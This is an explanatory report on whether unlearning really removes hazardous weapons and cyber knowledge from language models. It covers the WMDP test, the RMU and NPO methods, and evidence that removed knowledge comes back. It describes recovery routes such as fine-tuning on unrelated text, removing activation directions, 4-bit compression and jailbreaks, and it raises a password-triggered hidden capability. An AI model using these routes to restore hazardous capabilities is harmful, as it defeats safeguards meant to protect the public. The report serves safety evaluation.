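# Unlearning as a safety assurance: can removed hazardous capabilities be brought back, and what may developers and regulators claim?

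## What does it mean to say a model has unlearned something dangerous?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing an already trained AI model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or skills, while keeping the rest. Researchers first developed it to honour requests to delete personal data. More recently, they have applied it to knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer system. A developer who has done this may want to tell customers or a regulator that the model is now safer. How far they can rely on that claim depends on whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it, and on how easily someone could restore it by altering the model.

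The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training doesn't enter facts into the weights one at a time, so an engineer can't simply look one up there. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that an engineer can find and delete a row in a database, but a model's weights have no such row.

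A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which the developer trains it to predict a very large body of text, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. If that text includes hazardous science, the model learns from that too. Fine-tuning is further training on much less data and at much lower cost. Developers use it to turn the pretrained model into an assistant and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Many unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning, so anyone who can fine-tune the model afterwards has the same kind of tool the developer used.

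Who can do that depends on how the model is released. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Customers send text in and get text back, and the developer can screen requests, suspend accounts or replace the model. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Tampering is any change that someone makes after release to the weights or to the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text). It includes changes made without hostile intent, such as the compression people routinely use to fit open-weight models on cheaper hardware.

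The case for unlearning starts from the weakness of refusals. A model that refuses to explain something can still contain the knowledge, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argued that unlearning provides a deeper kind of safety, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has. This argument is sound if unlearning has actually removed the knowledge.

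### From deleting records to removing capabilities

Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that could forget particular data and everything derived from them. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gave the idea a practical use by letting individuals demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers commonly read this right as covering models trained on that data, though Bogen and colleagues note that the reading is still in dispute. Scrapping a whole model over one person's request would be extreme, and retraining it for every request would be too expensive. Researchers therefore looked for a less expensive edit that would leave the model as if the person's records had never been in the training data.

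That goal has an exact form. Call the training data D, the training procedure A, and the records to go the forget set S. What remains, D without S, is the retain set. Training involves chance (the starting weights and the order of the data are random), so the comparison is between two probability distributions over models: the one that the edit produces, U, and the one that retraining on the retain set would produce. In the usual definition, for every set R of possible models,

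Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the edited model is statistically the same as one that never saw the records. Larger values allow it to differ more.

Unlearning can succeed in this sense and still leave the model with the knowledge. A model retrained without a given page may still answer questions about the page's contents, because other pages cover the same material. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and still end up with a model that produces pictures resembling him. That outcome may be acceptable for a privacy request, but it defeats the purpose when the goal is to remove a weapons recipe.

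No developer can list all the training data behind a dangerous capability the way a deletion request lists the records to be removed. Knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus draws on thousands of papers, textbooks and forum posts, most of them harmless on their own. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a gradient of difficulty. Individual data points are fairly easy to trace. General knowledge spread over many documents is harder, and knowledge whose danger depends on who is asking is harder still. Capabilities that arise when a model combines several basic skills are the hardest, because no particular training example accounts for them. They warn that a model that has lost a specific chemical synthesis may rebuild it from the ordinary chemistry it kept. For this reason, they regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning.

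Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate terms for two goals. *Untraining* reverses the effect of the specific examples in the forget set. *Unlearning* treats those examples as a sample and aims to remove the whole concept or behaviour they represent, so that the model matches one that never trained on any instance of it. In their example, the dataset contains shapes and the forget set contains two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it misclassifies the star because stars are rare. After perfect unlearning, it fails on every circle and every star. If the forget set holds only examples that the model never memorised individually, perfect untraining changes almost nothing, while unlearning still requires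 major changes to the model.

The difference matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Goel and others in which algorithms built for untraining failed badly when the experimenters had identified only some of the corrupted training examples. Developers removing hazardous knowledge can never identify all the relevant examples either, and researchers who work on someone else's pretrained model may not even know whether their forget set was in its training data. The definition of unlearning also has a limit, because it requires a complete set of examples to imagine removing from the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that broad capabilities, such as detecting edges in an image, may have no natural set of examples, and they leave those out of scope. Knowing the name of a toxin clearly fits the definition, but skill at troubleshooting a failed laboratory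 procedure may not.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, call the term "machine unlearning" overused. They would reserve it for deleting a precisely specified dataset, judged against a model retrained without that data, and would call everything else suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, because safety targets come from policies rather than datasets. Someone who wants a model to forget bomb-making has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry, and no forget set (the data chosen for removal) can determine the answer.

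The two 2026 papers use "unlearning" in opposite ways. Yoon and colleagues reserve it for deleting records, which Triantafillou and colleagues want to call "untraining." Safety research follows neither usage consistently. More importantly, the papers agree that a claim of unlearning means little until whoever makes it names the model that the result is supposed to match. Yoon and colleagues concede that, for many products, it is often enough for the model not to answer, but they add that this falls short wherever the result has to survive later changes to the model. They also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that each use comes with an explicit guarantee and a matching test.

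### WMDP, the standard test

Most of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, reports 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Each question has four options, so a model with no knowledge of these subjects would score about 25% by guessing.

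Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, starting from accounts of how an attacker might proceed in each field, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because publishing truly dangerous questions would itself have been hazardous, the writers aimed at knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind, which is why the questions are called a "proxy". To check that the proxy tracks dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is reassuring about the choice of topics but less so about practical ability, since the private questions also tested knowledge.

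WMDP measures how much hazardous knowledge a model shows. It also serves as a target for unlearning methods, which try to push the score towards 25% while keeping scores on general tests steady. Li and colleagues measured chemistry knowledge but did not try to unlearn it, because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. Unlearning did cause such damage in biology, where their early method greatly lowered scores on introductory virology, though it left college biology largely intact.

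The WMDP test is still used to gauge hazard. Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page, part of a UK government collection of model tests, records an update from February 2026. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives four open-weight models scores between 78% and 86% in biology and between 65% and 77% in chemistry. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar range for chemistry, but cautions that a forced-choice test does not directly show that a model can help misuse chemicals. Li and colleagues had earlier expressed the same reservation about high scores, because a model may know the relevant facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon.

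They were more confident about low scores, which they took to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. That is a fair inference for a model that nobody has edited. But developers train an unlearned model specifically to do badly on this material, so a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the knowledge is well hidden. Yoon and colleagues therefore class WMDP as a test of suppression. The scoring method can also affect the result. Some testers check which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so refusals cannot change the score. Others have the model write its answer, and refusals can then lower the score even when the model could identify the right option.

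### Four claims of rising strength

A developer who reports that a model has "unlearned" bioweapons knowledge could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. The model does not answer ordinary questions on the subject. | Correct answers to plainly worded questions, or a test score well above chance. |
| 2. No prompt can elicit the answer. | A single prompt that works, whether a paraphrase, a translation or a jailbreak. |
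| 3. Tampering within a stated budget cannot restore the capability. | One successful attack that stays within the budget. |
| 4. The information is absent from the weights. | Recovery of knowledge that the tampering itself did not supply. |

Only the first of these is easy to establish. A WMDP score near 25% mostly establishes it, but only for the questions asked and the wording used.

Claim 2 covers every possible prompt, but a tester can only try some of them. Li and colleagues tested an early version of their method by running an automated search for jailbreaks on two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity. The search broke the original model almost at once but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after seven hours on a single graphics processor. This result supported the claim but did not prove it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information From Language Model Weights?*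 (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reports that other researchers later used handwritten jailbreaks to get hazardous information out of models treated with RMU, the method in the published version of Li and colleagues' paper.

Claim 3 is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker's budget, meaning the compute, data, skill and money the attacker is assumed to have. With enough of all four, an attacker can teach almost any model almost anything. The claim matters most for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain the weights directly. Li and colleagues wrote that their method does not prevent relearning (further training that brings back an unlearned capability) in open models, so they did not make this claim.

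Deeb and Roger give claim 4 a precise meaning. Suppose nobody could guess the answer to a question from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The weights still contain the answer after unlearning if they would have been predictably different had the true answer been the other year. Formally, unlearning U has removed the information only if I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

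Nobody can compute that for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They randomly split the unlearned facts into two groups, retrain the model on one group and then question it on the other. Because the facts are independent, learning the first group cannot teach the second, so any answers the model recovers must have been in the weights all along. To ensure this independence, they had to filter WMDP, because some of its questions tested skills and others relied on the same pieces of information. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better attack might have worked.

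Knowledge is usually called suppressed when the model does not show it but the weights still hold it, and removed when the weights no longer do. A broad skill cannot be split into independent facts, so the workable test of removal is whether restoring the skill takes about as much effort as teaching it to a comparable model that never saw the hazardous material, known as a never-trained baseline. A model can therefore satisfy claim 3 without satisfying claim 4, or the reverse. A method that only makes a model hard to fine-tune might satisfy claim 3 for a modest budget while leaving all the knowledge in place, and a model that lacks the knowledge could fail claim 3 if the budget is large enough to teach it from scratch.

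### Measuring how much comes back

Comparing attacks on different models calls for a common scale. The recovery fraction is the share of the performance lost through unlearning that tampering restores:

recovery fraction = (score after tampering − score after unlearning) ÷ (original score − score after unlearning)

To take invented figures, a model might score 64% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning, 30% after it and 58% after someone tampers with the model. Unlearning removed 34 points and tampering restored 28, so the recovery fraction is 28/34, or 82%. A fraction of zero means tampering restored nothing, and one means it restored everything. The fraction can exceed one if tampering also taught the model something new.

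Subtracting the unlearned score matters because guessing alone earns 25%. Simply dividing the tampered score by the original would give 58/64, or 91%, and the unlearned model would count as 47% recovered before any tampering. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" is also a simple ratio, but they retrain both models before comparing them, so their percentages do not translate directly into recovery fractions.

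The recovery fraction cannot support a conclusion on its own. It leaves out the effort involved, and 82% recovery after an hour's work on a rented machine is a very different finding from 82% after months in a well-equipped laboratory. It also does not separate recovered knowledge from new learning. If the same tampering raised a never-trained baseline from 30% to 56%, most of the 28-point gain in the example would probably be new learning, and the result would be little evidence of what unlearning had left behind. Sampling error also affects the fraction. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a margin of error of about two percentage points for its biology scores and more than four for chemistry, where there are fewer questions. An error of two points in the tampered score would move the example's recovery fraction by about six points, and an error of four and a half would move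 it by about thirteen.

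## Do unlearning methods remove knowledge or hide it?

The way unlearning methods work gives little reason to expect them to remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", the claim Li and colleagues made when they announced WMDP. Each method fine-tunes the model to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the model departs from what the developer wants. In three of the best-known methods, gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and representation misdirection, the loss measures the model's outputs or activations and includes no term for the knowledge that remains in the weights.

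### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training works by gradient descent. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the model's prediction error, makes that change, and repeats. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, so that the error rises. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ continues the text x with y. The loss to minimise is the average log-probability of the forget set:

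L_GA(θ) = E_forget[log π_θ(y|x)]

Gradient ascent on the text to be forgotten is meant to undo the original training on it and leave the model roughly as it would have been without that text.

The problem is that a logarithm has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the loss after the model has stopped producing the text. Cutting the text's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the loss exactly as much as cutting it from certainty to 1 in 100. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyzed this for a simple classifier in *Negative Preference Optimization*. After the classifier no longer predicts an example, each further training step on that example still moves the weights by about the same amount, for as long as training continues.

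Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned a model on all the biographies, used gradient ascent to make it unlearn some of them, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. The edited model briefly moved closer to the comparison model, then overshot it. Its general ability quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

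The usual remedy is to add ordinary training on the retain set, weighted by a coefficient α, which gives a method called gradient difference:

L_GD = −L_forget + α · L_retain

Here both terms on the right are ordinary prediction errors. The retain term slows the damage, but the forget term still has no natural stopping point.

### Negative preference optimization (NPO)

Zhang and colleagues took their fix from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They treated each text in the forget set as a rejected answer with no preferred partner. With π_ref for the original model, the loss becomes:

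L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E_forget[log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)]

This loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies each text's push by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio of the text's new probability to its original one. The multiplier is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β set to 1, it drops to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. As β approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 for any r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

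Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, NPO gave the first reasonable results for forgetting half the data or more, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. NPO is more stable, but the way its updates shrink is a weakness for erasing knowledge, because training on a text effectively stops once the model is unlikely to produce it, even if the weights still contain the knowledge.

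Both methods also teach the model which answer to avoid. Deeb and Roger illustrate their definition of removal with the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. A model that had never learned the date would split its probability about evenly, but one trained to make 1948 improbable favours 1949, and would have favoured 1948 if the true date were 1949. Anyone who knows how the model was trained can therefore infer the correct answer from the one it avoids, so by their definition the weights still hold the information. Similarly, a score well below 25% on a four-option test suggests that the model still holds the information, because a model that knew nothing would score about 25%.

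### Representation misdirection (RMU)

RMU, the published method of Li and colleagues, acts on activations rather than on output probabilities. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the two parts of its loss. Before training, the developer draws a random direction u in the space of activations and keeps it fixed. Training then pushes the model's activations on hazardous text, at one chosen layer, towards a large multiple of u, and holds its activations on other text close to those of the original model:

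L_RMU = E_forget‖M_new(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain‖M_new(x) − M_orig(x)‖²

M_new(x) and M_orig(x) are the activations of the edited and original models at that layer, and c is a large constant.

Li and colleagues first tried to train the model towards a beginner's state. In this early version, the target direction was the difference between the model's activations when it was told it was a novice in a subject and when it was told it was an expert. The published method instead uses a random direction, which has no particular connection with ignorance. The early version also updated only three layers of the network, so unlearning left the other layers, and any knowledge they stored, unchanged.

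The early version worked very well by the usual measure. It cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. None of the three rival methods tested got biology below 45%, and all of them lowered the MMLU score more. RMU is still the method that new techniques try to outperform. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports one that outperforms it on two models, again measuring forgetting by accuracy on WMDP.

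But a model can satisfy the loss just by recognising hazardous text and scrambling its activations in response. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* concludes that RMU works mostly this way, by disrupting the model's processing with noise, though some deeper effect remains possible. The gibberish that Li and colleagues got from their attempted jailbreak fits this account. A model that had never been trained on virology would probably write fluent sentences with wrong facts, so nonsense on that one subject is a sign of interference.

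Li and colleagues, however, trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. On models treated with the early version, the probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took to suggest that unlearning had done more than mask the knowledge superficially. Deeb and Roger reply that probes can only find knowledge that reaches the activations, so if the method scrambles the activations, a probe will fail even when the weights still contain the knowledge. They point out that probes fail on RMU models from which people have extracted answers with jailbreaks.

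Inspecting the weights directly would show whether unlearning had removed knowledge or hidden it, but nobody can yet do this for a large model. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues criticise the standard tests for measuring behaviour but not what remains in the parameters. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, presented at ICLR 2026, avoids the problem by studying a two-layer network small enough for researchers to inspect the knowledge encoded in its weights. For models of practical size, researchers have to look for remaining knowledge by trying to recover it.

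### Testing with held-out facts

Retraining an unlearned model on the forgotten material also teaches it that material. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting a set of independent facts, which is also how they approximate their definition of removal.

In one experiment, researchers unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the held-out fifth. The facts were independent, so the retraining data could not have taught the model the held-out ones. Guessing averages 25% on four-option questions, so accuracy well above that has to come from information that remained in the weights after unlearning.

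Retraining on some facts can revive others because unlearning suppressed them together. For example, if the model has learned to fail on dates in general, retraining it to answer some dates correctly weakens that tendency for all of them. If the dates left out of retraining had really been removed from the weights, the model would still be unable to recall them even after the tendency was completely gone.

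Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with three sets of facts learned in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and their filtered version of WMDP. They compared RMU, gradient difference, and a method that trains the model on text asserting each of the wrong answers. They used plain prose for unlearning, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, since a model that had forgotten a fact should fail in either format. For the main comparison, they set each method's strength so that it lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

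Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's held-out accuracy after retraining, as a share of the original model's held-out accuracy after retraining. It was above 88% for every method on every collection of pretrained facts. Retraining the original too is sensible, because practice with the question format might improve any model a little. They also ran the test on the RMU model that Li and colleagues released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

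Unlearning can leave knowledge recoverable even when it damages the rest of the model. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Even then, retraining restored high accuracy on the held-out dates. With no retain term, retraining still often restored the lost accuracy. A developer who accepts a worse model in exchange for stronger unlearning may therefore still not remove the knowledge.

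Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a model whose knowledge was known to be hidden, not removed. They taught a model random birthdays for made-up names, changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. To make the hiding precise, they trained the model to forget some people's birthdays and keep others'. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

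### The never-trained baseline

Some of a gain like that could be new learning rather than recovered knowledge. To estimate how much, evaluators can apply the same tampering to a model that was never trained on the hazardous material. If that model improves as fast as the unlearned one, the unlearned model probably had nothing left to recover. The speed of improvement matters more than the final score, because with enough training on the material itself, both models would eventually reach the same level.

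Deeb and Roger could run this comparison for the birthdays. They gave the same kind of retraining to a model that had never been trained on the invented people, and its highest accuracy on held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above guessing. The model with the hidden birthdays had reached 83%, a gap too large for new learning to explain.

Studies that only time relearning lack this baseline. Deeb and Roger note that if a model regains its score after some number of training steps, readers can't tell whether that number is small enough to indicate hiding unless they know how many steps a model that never learned the material would need. The baseline model also has to be similar in size and general ability. A weaker model would learn the material more slowly for reasons unrelated to unlearning, and the difference would look like recovery of hidden knowledge.

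For hazardous science, the right baseline is a model trained without the hazardous data, as in Triantafillou and colleagues' definition of unlearning, but building one would take a second pretraining run. Deeb and Roger had no such model for their historical dates or their WMDP questions. Their 88% figure therefore depends on their judgement that they had filtered out the overlaps, supported by the comparison with the retrained original. That judgement looks safe for the dates, since knowing the year of one event rarely reveals the year of another. It is less secure for WMDP, where questions within a field share much background knowledge.

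Tests like TOFU use invented facts because it is easy to get a baseline model that was never trained on them, but invented facts bring a different problem. In their main experiment on the random birthdays, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birthdays and then unlearned them with the ordinary methods. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. Guessing alone would give a recovery rate of at least 25%, so the first two methods seem to have removed nearly everything.

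This result came from correcting an error in the dataset. Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* explains that the first version listed some names twice with different birthdays, and with that version retraining brought the facts back. A reviewer's question led to the discovery of the error, and once the data was clean, retraining no longer recovered the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They have only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that a method can pass a test on freshly taught facts and still fail on knowledge from pretraining, which is where hazardous knowledge comes from. TOFU tests freshly taught facts, so NPO's good results on it may not carry over to hazardous knowledge.

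### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Even if unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a harsher edit might destroy it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Xu, Yue and colleagues looked for the point at which forgetting becomes permanent. They call forgetting reversible if a short round of relearning restores accuracy on the forget set almost to its original level, and catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set collapses too. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

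They worked mainly with two open-weight models of six and seven billion parameters, using gradient ascent, NPO, training on random labels, and variants of these. Their forget sets contained non-hazardous scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics. A single unlearning request lowered accuracy modestly, and relearning reversed most of the drop. For two of the methods, accuracy on the forget set returned to about 77%, compared with 78.9% before unlearning. The runs in which a model went through many requests in a row were more revealing.

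| Unlearning run (Yi-6B model) | Relearning data | Forget-set accuracy: original → unlearned → relearned | Retain-set accuracy: original → unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, small steps | Forget set | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, steps six times larger | Forget set | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Selective method, 50 requests | Half the retain set | 78.9 → 37.8 → 46.9 | 65.5 → 55.9 → 58.3 |
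| Selective method, 50 requests, larger steps | Unrelated text | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |

After unlearning, the two gradient-ascent models appeared equally damaged, but relearning restored one completely and the other hardly at all. Accuracy scores taken before relearning could not reliably distinguish them, but measurements of their activations could. Xu and colleagues calculated how far each layer's typical activations had drifted from the original model's. Before relearning, the drift averaged about 12 units in the model that recovered and 133 in the one that did not. After relearning, it was 1.4 in the first and still 105 in the second.

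Their explanation is that a small change near a model's output can ruin its answers while the earlier layers work almost as before, so relearning has little to repair. Larger changes spread over many layers compound until they destroy the original structure. In their experiments, however, these changes also destroyed the model's other abilities.

Xu and colleagues did not compare these runs with a never-trained baseline, so the gains on the forget set may partly reflect new learning from the relearning data. Some runs ended above the original accuracy, which could also be a sign of new learning, although Xu and colleagues think unlearning may have sharpened the relevant features. The retain-set column in the first row is better evidence of hidden knowledge. Accuracy there rose from 6.2% to 65.0% even though the relearning data contained none of the retain set, which is hard to explain unless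 the weights had kept the ability throughout.

Xu and colleagues never saw the ideal outcome in their main experiments. They came closest with a selective method, which changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. The last two rows of the table show the results. The recovery fraction after relearning was 22% in one run and 7% in the other. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". They are right to say "seemingly", because the relearning data left out the forget set, which made the attacker weaker than in the gradient-ascent runs. The models also lost between 10 and 14 points on the material they were supposed to keep, which many developers would regard as too much.

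### How far the tests reach

All these experiments measure a proxy for knowledge, usually accuracy on short questions. The 88% in Deeb and Roger's result includes answers that the model would have got right by guessing. Suppose the original model scored 60% after retraining and the unlearned one scored 52.8%, which is 88% of that. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves 27.8 points out of 35, or 79%. About a fifth of the knowledge might then be gone, or the retraining might have failed to recover it. The gap could also be partly noise, since Deeb and Roger put the sampling error on each accuracy at up to 5.5 points. Their results rule out anything close to full removal for the methods they tested, but those methods may have removed some knowledge.

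A model could also pass the held-out test without having lost any knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts might not recover the others. The discussion under Roger's post includes a worse case, in which a model resists fine-tuning and recalls the hazardous material only when the prompt contains a secret password. The test would find nothing, although the information would still be in the weights. Roger replies that existing attempts to make models resist fine-tuning all fail under modest variations of the attack, so for now a tester who tries those variations should not be fooled.

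The largest gap in the evidence concerns skills, which a tester cannot split into independent facts. Deeb and Roger say that their method does not cover capabilities such as coding. Roger suggests in his post that many skills depend on pieces of information that a developer could remove in the same way, as writing Python depends on knowing its syntax. A commenter on the post objects that models may store skills in different circuits from random facts, in which case the two might respond differently to unlearning. Neither offers experimental evidence, so the best evidence that unlearning hides knowledge is about facts, while the dangerous part of a weapons capability may be skills.

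## How little does it take to bring the capability back?

Unlearning that only hides knowledge still gives some protection if the knowledge is hard to recover, but experiments since 2024 have recovered it with little effort. In several of them, researchers restored knowledge without supplying any of it to the model. Even quantization, which many people use to run a model on their own computer, can restore it.

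### Early results

One of the earliest results, from 2024, concerns RMU, a method that scrambles a model's activations when it reads hazardous text. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous capability by fine-tuning RMU models on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects.

Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the model recovered knowledge it already had. A small disturbance to the weights may have been enough to stop the scrambling. Łucki and colleagues also recovered most of the capability without any training, by removing particular directions from the model's activations.

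These attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attackers designed them with knowledge of the defence. Li and colleagues ran a standard automated jailbreak search on their early version, so the search's failure did not show whether the method would withstand an attacker who had read the paper describing it.

The recovery methods that Łucki and colleagues used in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) require access to the model's weights, or a developer that lets customers fine-tune through its service. Li and colleagues proposed that the provider of a closed model facing harmful fine-tuning by customers could apply unlearning afterwards, before serving the altered model. The provider would then have to repeat the unlearning, and the tests of it, for every customer's version. This isn't possible for an open-weight model, because users can alter the model after any unlearning the developer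 applies.

Another team, presenting at the machine learning conference ICLR, studied an attacker with a small amount of public text loosely related to the forgotten subject. After fine-tuning on harmless text from a neighbouring field, an unlearned model produced harmful knowledge about biological weapons. General encyclopedia-style information about the Harry Potter books also led a model to reproduce memorised passages word for word. The team compared the effect to jogging someone's memory and found the same weakness on three widely used unlearning benchmarks.

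The Harry Potter case is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than the case that used text from a neighbouring field. Text from a neighbouring field can teach background that helps a model work out an answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticises recovery tests on this ground, arguing that they often put new information into the model and then count it as recovered. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the Harry Potter case, since a general description of a novel does not contain its sentences. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, because in both cases the model produced the forgotten material without the attacker having to find it first.

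### Changes made for ordinary reasons

People often fine-tune open-weight models to answer customers' questions or write in a house style. This is training on unrelated data, which is what undid RMU, so it could plausibly restore hazardous knowledge too, though not necessarily in every case. Łucki and colleagues were trying to recover the knowledge and could adjust their approach until it worked, whereas a company training a customer-service assistant never checks whether its model has regained any virology. Few measurements of routine fine-tuning have been published, so the size of the risk is unknown.

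One possible explanation for such accidents is that unlearned models have only learned to refuse, and that later training wears the refusals away. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on LessWrong, tests this on models made to forget WMDP's biology material using six methods. It looks for a direction in each model's activations that controls refusal, and finds a clean one in only one model. Removing that direction cut the model's refusal rate from 98% to zero. The other models' unlearning evidently did not depend on such a simple refusal mechanism, so checking that a fine-tuned model still refuses would not show whether its unlearning had survived.

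Compression is the better-documented way to bring a capability back by accident. Developers normally store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory, and at 4 bits each weight can take only 16 values within its scale. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, another forum post, notes that developers and users rarely run language models in their original form. It describes a 2024 experiment by Zhang and others (not the Zhang behind NPO) in which compressing unlearned models to 4 bits recovered a substantial fraction of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

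Rounding may explain this, because it can erase small changes to a weight. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both numbers round to 0.4, so the weight ends up the same in the compressed model as it would have without unlearning. The change survives only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two permitted values. A developer who wants to preserve the model's other abilities has to keep the changes small, which makes rounding more likely to erase them.

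Models in the Zhang experiment are usually quoted as showing about 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after compression. These figures are second-hand, so anyone building a safety argument on them should check the original paper. If the figures are right, compression restored 62 of the 79 percentage points that unlearning had removed, a recovery fraction of about 78%.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a later benchmark, reports similar results. It compares three ways of recovering knowledge without adding any, using single-hop questions, which ask for one fact, and multi-hop questions, which require the model to chain several together. In one set of results for the unlearning method gradient ascent, compression recovered 79.7% of the knowledge on single-hop questions and 84.0% on multi-hop ones. The other two techniques recovered between 8.6% and 18%. The same unlearned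 model can therefore look fairly robust or almost unprotected, depending on which technique the tester chooses.

After unlearning with RMU, NPO or gradient ascent, answers to multi-hop questions were often easier to recover than answers to single-hop ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* takes this as a sign that unlearning blocks the direct route to a fact but leaves its connections to other facts largely intact. This matters for hazardous subjects because a useful answer usually draws on several facts.

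A user can compress a model without training data, knowledge of the subject or any intention to recover the removed capability. Many users will never run the full-precision model, so a developer who tests only that version has not tested the versions those users run.

### Evidence from 2026

Newer unlearning methods are still vulnerable to relearning, but to very different degrees. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives the clearest comparison because it applies the same relearning budget to every treated model it tests, across four base models including Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Zephyr-7B. Sixteen of the treated models regained more than five percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. The largest gains were on Zephyr, where RMU and another method, RSV, had reduced accuracy to near chance. Relearning raised accuracy by 27.8 points for the RMU model and 26.9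 points for the RSV model.

On three of the four base models, the attack restored the most capability after unlearning with the methods that had looked best beforehand. A developer who picks a method by its WMDP score therefore risks picking one that is easy to reverse.

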